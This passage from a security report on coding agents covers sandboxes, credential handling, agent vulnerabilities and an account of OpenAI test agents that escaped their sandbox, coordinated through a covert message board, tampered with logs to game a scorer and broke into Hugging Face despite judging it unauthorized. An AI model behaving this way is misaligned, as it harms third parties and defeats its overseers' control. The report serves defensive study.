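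Jing also checked whether the guard's tests could detect faults in it. The guard had given the right verdict on all 61 cases in a fixed set, but a guard can pass such a set because its author wrote the rules to fit those cases. Jing introduced 50 deliberate faults into the guard, one at a time, and reran the tests after each. The tests detected 46 of them. Three of the four undetected faults revealed situations that no test case covered, and the fourth went undetected only while a particular file was in the test folder.

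## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

When Li let ShellPlan approve a test runner, some tests wrote files that the policy prohibited, and ShellPlan could not stop them once they had started. A sandbox still restricts the program at that point, even if a guard has misjudged the command. How much harm it prevents depends on what the user has left accessible to the program.

### Limits on files and system calls

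To open a file, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the request. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Apple's Seatbelt framework to have the kernel restrict what a command can access. On Linux, both use Bubblewrap, a small launcher that gives a command its own view of the file system, in which the project folder is writable and most other folders are read-only. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, but Claude Code doesn't, so its commands run unsandboxed there unless the user installs a Linux environment.

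These limits stop a downloaded script, a test or a pickle file from changing anything outside the project, whatever code it contains. They leave the project open to damage because the agent must be able to edit it. By default, they also restrict reading much less than writing. OpenAI recommends extra rules to make files such as local secrets unreadable.

Both products keep a few files inside the project read-only. A command that could edit the agent's settings could add a hook or an MCP server, which would later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects its settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration, while Codex protects the entire `.git` folder. Protecting Git's hooks prevents an install script from adding code that runs at every later commit.

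A system-call filter, usually seccomp on Linux, blocks whole kinds of requests to the kernel. Almost no build needs to load a kernel module, for instance, so the sandbox can block that for every program. But a basic filter can't check file names, so it can't distinguish a compiler reading source code from a script reading a private key. It mainly keeps programs from getting around the other limits. In Claude Code on Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to reach services on the same machine, such as Docker. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole host.

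*Sandlock* (2026) combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files and network ports. A supervising program makes the decisions that depend on what the command is doing at the time.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container can hold the whole agent, including the file tools, MCP servers and hooks that Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out. Processes in a container have their own file system and usually their own network, but they share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let them escape. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. gVisor is a compromise between the two. It puts a second kernel between the container and the host, but *Sandlock* notes that this makes build tools slower and less compatible.

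According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenHands can run its work in Docker, on a remote machine or in the cloud. Gemini CLI's sandbox options on Linux include Docker, gVisor and Bubblewrap.

Containers and virtual machines protect the host from the same kinds of code as file limits do, and also from plugins and MCP servers that run inside them. They do not protect anything the user puts inside with the agent. Anthropic says sessions that skip all prompts should always run in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole process, because the sandbox for shell commands is not enough. OpenAI's Codex documentation warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials.

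### Outbound network rules

Codex keeps network access off by default. A user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse them. The proxy's allowlist starts empty.

Claude Code's sandbox always sends connections through a proxy, and its list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the domain together with the command instead. In the mode that skips all prompts, the proxy permits domains not on the list unless the user or an administrator has set a strict allowlist.

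Outbound rules can stop a program from fetching more code or sending data to an unfamiliar server. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox also gives each command a private network, so other machines cannot reach a test server that the command starts. Neither measure prevents damage to the project's files.

The rules also identify servers by domain name, which is not fully reliable. Claude Code's proxy normally accepts the name a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that the program might reach a server outside the list. Codex checks whether a permitted name leads to a machine on a private network, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk.

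### A malicious package under three sets of limits

Suppose an agent runs `npm ci` in an online shop's project, and one of several hundred packages has a malicious install script. The guard allows the command. The developer keeps SSH keys in their home folder, a payment key in the project's `.env` file and a GitHub token in an environment variable.

| | Full user rights | Sandbox, no network | Sandbox, package registry only |
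|---|---|---|---|
| Does the installation work? | Yes | Only from saved copies of the packages | Yes |
| What can the script read? | Everything the user can | Nearly the same, unless the user blocks files and variables | The same as without a network |
| What can it change? | All the user's files | Project and temporary files, except protected ones | The same as without a network |
| Where can it send data? | Anywhere | Nowhere directly | To the registry |

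With full rights, the script can copy all three secrets to a stranger's server before npm has finished. It can also edit the shell's startup file so that its code runs again whenever the developer opens a terminal, even after the package is removed.

Without a network, `npm ci` normally fails because it cannot download anything. If npm has saved copies from an earlier installation, the script runs and can still read the secrets, but it cannot contact its author. It might instead alter the shop's payment code, causing harm once the team deploys it, or copy the payment key into a file that the agent later commits. Anything the script prints also goes back to the model and could contain instructions. In Claude Code, the web and MCP tools that the model might then use are outside the sandbox.

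If the sandbox can reach only the registry, the installation works normally and the script can send data only there. Public registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so a script with a publishing credential could upload the secrets unless the proxy blocks it. An internal service that only supplies packages is safer, but it can also have flaws. OpenAI provided such a service to sandboxes without internet access, and reported in August 2026 that agents had used a flaw in it to get out.

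A team can get most of the benefit of both sandboxes by installing packages in two steps. npm first downloads the packages with network access and `--ignore-scripts`, then runs their install scripts without network access. Packages whose scripts download a prebuilt program would fail in the second step.

Codex's cloud version also works in two phases. During setup, it has network access and any secrets the user has configured. It removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from the agent but probably not from a malicious dependency, because packages installed during setup would run their scripts while the secrets and the network are available.

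### Codex's read-only sandbox by itself

Li also tested Codex's read-only sandbox without any rules allowing particular commands. It prevented every lasting file change in 33 cases from published advisories, 55 cases that misuse ordinary utilities, and 28 cases that target the project's files or Git's own data. With a matching set of "allow" rules, Codex's checker approved 7, 39 and 15 of these cases, respectively. Li found that an "allow" rule in Codex also removed the sandbox, so approval and confinement must be independent.

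These sandbox tests measured only lasting file changes, not whether a program read a private file or started another program. A read-only sandbox is too strict for most coding work because the agent cannot edit anything.

In the mode that allows writing in the project, the sandbox still prevented all changes outside the project in 968 other attack cases, and it protected Git's data in all eight cases that targeted that data. It permitted all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as that mode is designed to do. Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands rated 27 of these 28 project-file and Git cases as safe, so the user would usually get no warning before an agent deleted source code. A recent commit or a backup would help more here than the sandbox or the command check.

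A sandbox can also be off without the user noticing. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a program the sandbox needs is missing, though users can set it to refuse to start instead. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in tightly restricted environments, checks the restrictions before each agent starts. One set of probes attempts forbidden operations directly, another tries to get around the limits, and a third checks that permitted operations still work.

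### Credentials that programs cannot copy

In all three versions of the package case, the script could read the developer's keys. Claude Code can hide them, but only if the user lists each file and variable. It can block a credential or mask it by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. With masking, a program can use a GitHub token without being able to read it. The user should name the hosts for each credential, because otherwise the proxy will insert the real value in requests to any allowed domain.

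Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, argue that the usual practice of giving an agent a key is unsafe because the agent can reveal the key as well as use it. Their prototype keeps the key in a separate program, a broker, that performs only specific actions for the agent. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the agent receives permission for one action instead of a secret that works for many.

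*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, puts a similar proxy in a second container beside each agent. An audit had found keys in startup files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. With the second container, an intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot steal the keys. The proxy also limits how many requests the agent sends, how large they are and where they go.

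Credentials can also do less damage if they expire quickly and grant little access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the common types. A static API key works for anyone who has it, often grants broad access and lasts until somebody revokes it. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, lets a user give an agent a separate token. Some tokens also require proof that the sender holds a second key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

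If the GitHub token in the package case could only read one repository and expired after an hour, a thief could not use it to change that repository or open any other. But an install script runs in seconds, so it could still copy the repository before the token expired. Kim and colleagues add that sharing credentials among several agents makes it harder to limit each agent's access and to trace which agent used which credential.

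### Terok combines the limits

Terok is an open-source environment that lets a coding agent work without approval prompts. Vyskočil and colleagues describe its design in their August 2026 paper. They treat the model, any instructions planted in what it reads, and the code it writes as untrusted. They trust the host computer, its kernel and the software that isolates the agent.

They first expected a container to be enough, but soon found that it left too many routes open. Terok therefore has four safeguards:

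- Each task runs in its own container, without administrator rights on the host. A small virtual machine is available as an experimental alternative.
- A firewall blocks outbound connections unless the user has allowed the destination. It can start with a prepared list, and it shows a desktop notification when it needs a decision.
- A credential vault keeps keys outside the container and inserts them into outgoing requests.
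- A Git gateway gives the agent a copy of the repository. The agent can commit and push there freely, but only the user can send the result to the team's real repository.

The vault must also hide the key that the agent's own program uses to access its model. Otherwise, a malicious dependency could steal that key. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a supply-chain attack in March 2026 that tried to do so.

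In the package case, Terok would confine the script to one task's container and keep the real keys out of it. The script could still change the shop's code, and the user would have to notice the change at the gateway. Vyskočil and colleagues admit this is difficult, especially if someone has hidden it on purpose. Still, reviewing one finished result is a better use of the user's limited attention than reviewing hundreds of commands.

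Terok does not protect against an escape from the container or virtual machine, a compromised host, or a dishonest model provider. The paper explains the design but does not measure how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

### Penetration tests of two agent systems

Eykholt and colleagues offer some evidence of what happens when confinement is weak. In 2025 they tested two proprietary systems that had been through stricter development and review than most open-source agents. They published the results in May 2026.

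The first, the GitHub assistant, had an allowlist, a list of banned options and a ban on redirection. Its developers had chosen the allowed commands partly by looking at what agents used in benchmarks. Some of those commands could start other programs, so the testers could run their own code. They then opened a connection from the container to a server they controlled. From the container they could also reach cloud storage holding copies of other customers' subscribed repositories, so one planted bug report could have exposed code from unrelated projects.

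On the second system, the chatbot platform, the testers asked for code that would open a similar connection. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The container had little system-call filtering and could reach sensitive resources on the host.

The team behind the GitHub assistant had relied on a cloud platform that already hosted ordinary applications safely. The platform's monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it did not flag an agent's commands, which came from a trusted internal service.

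| Weakness | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Connection from the container to the testers' server | Outbound rules that permit only named services |
| Access to other repositories in cloud storage | A credential for the current repository only |
| Files left by earlier chatbot sessions | New storage for every session |
| Certificates and internal details in the container | A minimal container with no leftover secrets |

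Two tests are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had access to the GitHub assistant's code, although they believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside. They recommend strict limits on outbound network traffic, access limited to what the current task needs, minimal containers, and better logs of what agents do.

Confinement would not have solved every problem the researchers found. The GitHub assistant sometimes relied on an invented error message over the code available to it, and then recommended a harmful change. Making that recommendation required only the access the assistant needed for its job.

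### Broken builds and blocked work

Many ordinary tools fail in a sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker does not work, and most database clients and plain `ssh` cannot connect even to an allowed host because they do not use the proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed test cannot connect directly to a database running elsewhere on the same computer. On macOS, some command-line tools for GitHub and cloud services reject the certificates they receive.

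Protecting Git's files also interferes with normal work. Committing requires writing to `.git`, so Codex has to leave its default sandbox to do it. Claude Code can commit because it protects only the hooks and configuration in `.git`, but that would probably stop a package from setting up a team's formatting hook.

Network limits can make a task fail partway through. *Permission Denied* allows 205 domains that developers commonly use and adds none for particular tasks. A project that downloads a font or a dataset from any other site would receive only an error. An agent might find a substitute, or it might waste time trying to repair working code.

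In OpenAI's internal snapshot of Auto-review, about 7 per cent of actions needed to go beyond the sandbox, so an agent could need to do so dozens of times in a long session.

Users often respond by making exceptions. In Claude Code, a user can exclude a command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the user's full access, not just the one extra permission it needed. Anthropic warns that if an excluded program follows instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and then run the program outside the sandbox. If a program needs only one more folder or domain, allowing access to just that is much safer.

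Claude Code may also offer to run a failed command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But if the user has already written an "allow" rule for the command, that rule approves the second attempt too. A stricter setting turns off these retries, but more commands will fail.

### Misuse of a permitted service

Even a perfect sandbox has to let an agent use the services its task requires. Suppose an agent is allowed to use GitHub to fix a private project. If it posts the private code publicly on GitHub, the firewall allows the connection because the domain is approved, and the vault supplies a valid token.

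*Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, identifies this weakness in credentials tied only to a domain. Many customers of a large online service share its domain, so the domain does not show whose data a request affects or who can read that data afterwards. The proxy would have to inspect the request itself and allow changes to one repository, for example, but block the creation of public pages.

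Narrower credentials also help. An agent that analyses a shop's sales needs a database account that can read orders but not delete them. Limiting access is harder when the job requires a dangerous permission. An agent that can update prices can also set them all to zero. The shop could limit how far a price may move in one day, but it would have to choose that limit from its knowledge of the business. No credential type in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* can establish that the agent is using its access for the purpose the user intended.

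## Advisories and incidents from deployed agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from commands and tasks that researchers chose, but advisories and incident reports describe software and systems people were already using. In several of these cases, harmful code could run without any command reaching a guardrail.

### What the count of 171 advisories measures

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix. Most have an identifier from CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, or from GitHub's advisory database. Counting each identifier once, Li found 171 advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's approval check for shell commands, or about 11 a month. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them. The other 58 concern ten agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Roo Code, Mistral Vibe, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI, GitHub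 Copilot, Amazon Q and Ollama.

These figures do not show that OpenClaw is the most dangerous agent, because a flaw is counted only if someone reports it and an advisory is published. OpenClaw may have more flaws than the others, more people may have searched its code, or its maintainers may publish advisories for problems that another company would fix quietly. The figures also do not account for how many people use each agent.

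The number of advisories may also exceed the number of root causes, because Li merged only repeated identifiers. A single badly designed parser could account for several advisories.

An agent can also share a known weakness without appearing in the count. Li submitted inputs from published advisories to the eight products' checkers, under the same read-only policy as far as each product's settings allowed. Of the 33 inputs that had a prohibited effect in Bash, Cline's and Qwen Code's checkers each approved 21, and Roo Code's approved 17. Cline and Qwen Code are not among the ten agents in the count.

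The count also does not measure how often attackers used any of these flaws. Researchers find many flaws that vendors fix before anyone exploits them, and a victim may never learn that the attacker got in through an agent.

### Programs that start before the user agrees

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code found at Check Point Research, part of a security company. When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the files there. Those files may include project settings that list commands to run at startup and MCP servers to connect to. Claude Code starts these programs itself, so the model never proposes a command for the guard to check.

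| What a project's settings could do | Anthropic's fix | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, with no further question | A clearer warning in the prompt | 36 |
| Start MCP servers before the user had answered the prompt | Servers wait for the user's approval | 19 |
| Send the user's API key to another server before the user had answered | No requests until the user accepts | 61 |

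Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before Donenfeld and Vanunu published their account in February 2026. Exploiting the API key flaw required no unfamiliar code, because Claude Code sent the key in its ordinary requests. This flaw could also affect more people than the other two, because one key may give access to files that a whole team shares.

The fix for the startup commands clarified the warning shown to users but did not limit what Claude Code could do after they agreed. The old prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", which a careful user could take to mean that another prompt would follow. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, describes the flaw as a warning that did not properly explain the consequences of clicking "yes". A clearer warning helps users who read it, but in Anthropic's own experiment with planted commands, most testers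 approved a clearly dangerous one.

The public record for the MCP flaw shows how little an advisory can tell readers about actual attacks. GCVE (2025) lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10, a rating based on how much harm an attack would do and how easy it would be to carry out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for known exploitation, but it did so about seven hours after the record appeared. The record also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation attempts in the next 30 days. On 29 October 2026, more than a year after the fix, it was about 25 per cent, higher than for nearly 98 per cent of scored flaws. Claude Code updates itself by default, so few users should still have had the vulnerable version by then.

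Similar flaws kept appearing. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), published in March, Claude Code read its permission mode from files that included the project's own settings before it determined whether to show the trust prompt. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), published in April, it also used one of the project's Git files to check whether the user had already trusted the folder, without validating the file's contents. Including the three from Check Point, there were five advisories in about eight months in which a stranger's files influenced the agent before the user had given informed consent.

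Each repair closed one route, but an agent reads many files at startup, and its developers have to find every one that can affect what runs. Codex has also had trouble at startup. Li found that Codex triggered a program before the model had proposed anything.

### A pinned plugin that could still change

A plugin can become malicious after it passes review. Agents therefore let a marketplace pin a plugin by recording the hash of the version that was reviewed. The agent is supposed to install only that version.

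In Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, researchers at the security company AIR describe a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins pinned to a specific version. Each agent requested the pinned version but did not check that it had received that version. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code without changing the recorded hash. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a substitution could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any further action on their part.

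A command guard does not check this update, because the agent's own updater fetches the code without a model proposing it. Reviewing the plugin does not help either, because the code that runs is different from the code that was reviewed. `npm ci` compares each download with its recorded hash, a simple check that is missing here.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. By the time of the report in September, their responses differed.

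| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix, because Google is retiring the product and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who used them were unaffected, so it has a reason to make the danger sound large. It calls the flaw "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", although Donenfeld and Vanunu had described their findings as a supply-chain risk seven months earlier. AIR also acknowledges that the attack works only on some code-hosting services and that GitHub's rules prevent it, which leaves a great many plugins unexposed to the attack.

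The danger is still real. AIR says that its own test plugin reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed, and that the company found 925 hijacked skills in active use on 134,000 agents. If the company's own figures are even roughly right, people who control a plugin can reach many machines quickly. Pinning was meant to limit what they could do afterwards.

### A login address that reached a shell

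The flaw in OpenCode involved remote MCP servers, which run on somebody else's machine. When a user connects to one, it may require a login and send OpenCode a web address to open in the browser. On Windows, a software component that OpenCode used passed that address through PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could interpret part of the address as a command.

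This is the same mistake as pasting a bug report's title into a shell command. A server's owner could exploit it to run code on the developer's machine during login, without further action by the user. OpenCode's permission rules cover actions that an agent requests, but here the agent had requested nothing, and the text that reached the shell came from the server.

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Pillar Security found the flaw and reported it privately at the end of August 2026. A month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", the set of attackers and attacks that a product is meant to withstand. Anomaly still released a fix in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, but without a CVE identifier or an advisory. Pillar published its findings on 19 October and rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

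Anomaly added a check on the type of address, but Pillar says this could not have stopped the attack alone, because an ordinary HTTPS address could carry it. The effective fix was an update to the component, which now quotes the address correctly. Pillar recommends keeping such addresses out of the shell altogether.

A few days earlier, OpenCode had confirmed an actual breach of its Console, a service through which teams share access to AI models. The breach exposed the model provider keys that users had stored there. Pillar says the two cases are unrelated. The breach does show a drawback of protecting keys from agents by storing them in a separate service. This can keep a key away from a malicious install script, but it also puts many people's keys in one place, so a failure there affects all of them.

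### Disputes over what counts as an attack

Anomaly's reply to Pillar appears to follow a written policy. A copy of OpenCode's security policy lists the behaviour of user-configured external MCP servers as out of scope. It also excludes sandbox escapes, because the permission system "is not a sandbox". The policy advises users who need isolation to run OpenCode in a container or virtual machine.

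There is a reasonable case for such a policy. The user chose the server, and no maintainer can vouch for every server users might add. A malicious server could do harm without any flaw in OpenCode, for instance by returning false data or planted instructions. A small team that accepted responsibility for all of this would have too many reports to answer.

The argument works well for local MCP servers. A local server already runs on the user's machine with the user's rights, so a flaw that lets it run code gives it nothing new. A remote server normally cannot run anything on that machine, but a flaw in software that OpenCode shipped allowed it to. People do not expect that visiting a website authorises its owner to run programs on their computer, and someone who connects an agent to an online calendar would probably expect the same protection. The researchers seem right on this point. The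 developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested made a similar mistake about consent.

Pillar's rating of 9.8 is more debatable. Under version 3.1 of the usual scoring system, an easy remote attack that takes over the target completely scores 9.8 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 8.8 if the victim does. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the MCP flaw in Claude Code 8.8. If Pillar used that version, it could reach 9.8 only by not counting the user's decision to connect to the server as an action by the victim. There is also no CVE record, and so no score from a second organisation to compare with Pillar's.

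Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a program could start from project settings that had changed after the user accepted the folder's trust prompt, for example when a maintainer switched to a contributor's branch to review it. Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trust in a folder covers content added later, as it does in Microsoft's editor VS Code, and the prompt's threat model excludes malicious changes to a trusted project.

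Whether it counts as a flaw when a project's settings cause a program to start depends on the circumstances. Anthropic treated it as a flaw when the program started before the user answered the prompt. When the program started after an unclear prompt, the flaw was in the prompt's wording. Anthropic does not consider it a flaw when a stranger's change starts a program in a folder the user has already trusted. Claude Code therefore protects users from malicious project settings before they answer the prompt, but not from later changes to a folder they have trusted.

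Immersive Labs proposes that the agent record a hash of each settings file when the user grants trust, and ask again if a file changes. Settings change much less often than test files, so this would cause few prompts and users might read them. Immersive Labs accepts that some users would still approve without reading.

A third dispute concerns MCP as a whole. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, researchers at OX Security found that the official software kits for building MCP programs allowed outsiders to run code on vulnerable systems. They estimated that up to 200,000 servers were affected. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, which leaves each developer who builds on MCP to handle the problem.

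OpenCode users who installed version 1.18.33 are protected from the flaw that Pillar found. Security scanners look for published identifiers, and this flaw has none, so they will not alert a company if some of its developers still run version 1.18.32. Anomaly has also not committed to fixing or announcing the next flaw of this type. Vendors usually publish no advisory for problems they consider out of scope, so a narrow threat model makes a product look better in any count like Li's. Li's count does not include OpenCode, but this flaw would not have added to OpenCode's total if it had.

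### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

All of these product flaws could have let an outsider attack an agent's user. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of it. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service that had it.

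OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not reach, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get the documents through the package service, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials for the service. By 26 May, some of them had also found a flaw that gave them internet access, partly by using information from the board.

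Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responding staff linked the activity, including the message board, to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw and built a new message board.

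Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents combined these with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data, another case of data being executed as code. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems. They took full control of at least one machine, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

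Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July, eventually gaining administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

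### Why the agents kept going

Early accounts suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Later evidence makes the agents' motive harder to explain. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, examined the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some of their attempts involved tampering with logs.

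OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents broke in. Some had read in the published description of ExploitGym that a solution counts only if the agent used the intended flaw to get the flag. Most already had the flag and believed it was not enough. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got the flag, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

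Fortune also described the models as unaware that they were hacking. Records OpenAI published later contradict this for at least some of them. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another agent paused over a similar doubt, and a third then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, some agents likewise identified a danger and caused the harm anyway.

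The hardest tasks contributed heavily to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods when they had more time to reason. Giving agents credit for correctly reporting a task as impossible might have removed much of the pressure.

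### Controls that were missing, and what changed

| Control | Before the intrusion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Sandboxes could use a package service that had internet access | Blocks on known routes in July, then stricter limits on internet access |
| Credentials | Many workloads shared one credential for the service | Removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July |
| Separation of agents | Agents on unrelated tasks could write to the same service | More isolated sandboxes |
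| Safeguards around the model | Switched off for the test | More monitoring of the models' written reasoning |
| Incident response | The test continued after the alert of 27 June | A centralised response process |

OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and delayed some of its largest training runs. It concluded that the intrusion was a failure of the model's alignment (its aims and judgement) as much as of security.

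A command guard would probably have missed the start of the incident. The agents formed the first message board by writing files to a service they had permission to use, and later they put messages in folder names. Each of those actions looks harmless. The later attacks would have been easier to recognise. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails in its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but it made this judgement after the event, about safeguards it had turned off. OpenAI also says it used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor with which it reviewed the records, so the monitor's results would overstate what an earlier version could have caught.

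Detection alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who saw the 27 June alert, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, understood what the agents were doing. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board or realise why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

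The repairs of 5 and 6 July held for two or three days. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but kept the service that made them useful, which both the agents and the internet could reach. Agents capable of finding new flaws needed only one more. For such agents, a sandbox with no connected service would be much safer than one with a well-maintained service, although they would be limited to preinstalled packages.

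### How much the investigations could establish

Most of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to investigate thoroughly but also an interest in how the incident was presented. The three outside researchers worked at its offices for six days in total. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

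OpenAI chose the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt both give it as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report lists 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the May training runs, where the behaviour began, and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

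METR has since asked for much more access in future cases, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI's explanation is that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together, which is plausible but untested without experiments like these.

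This well-documented case proves that agents can escape a sandbox that experienced engineers built, and the dates show which repair came too late and which did not last. The rate of such escapes is unknown because nobody has published how many comparable test runs ended without one. The conditions were also unusual, since the safeguards were off and the agents' assigned task was to exploit software. A coding agent on a developer's laptop could be far less likely to behave this way.

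Cases also become public unevenly. The July attack became public because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. On 26 May, in an unrelated research run, other OpenAI agents had used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between the two incidents, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the May incident if the July attack had not prompted an investigation.
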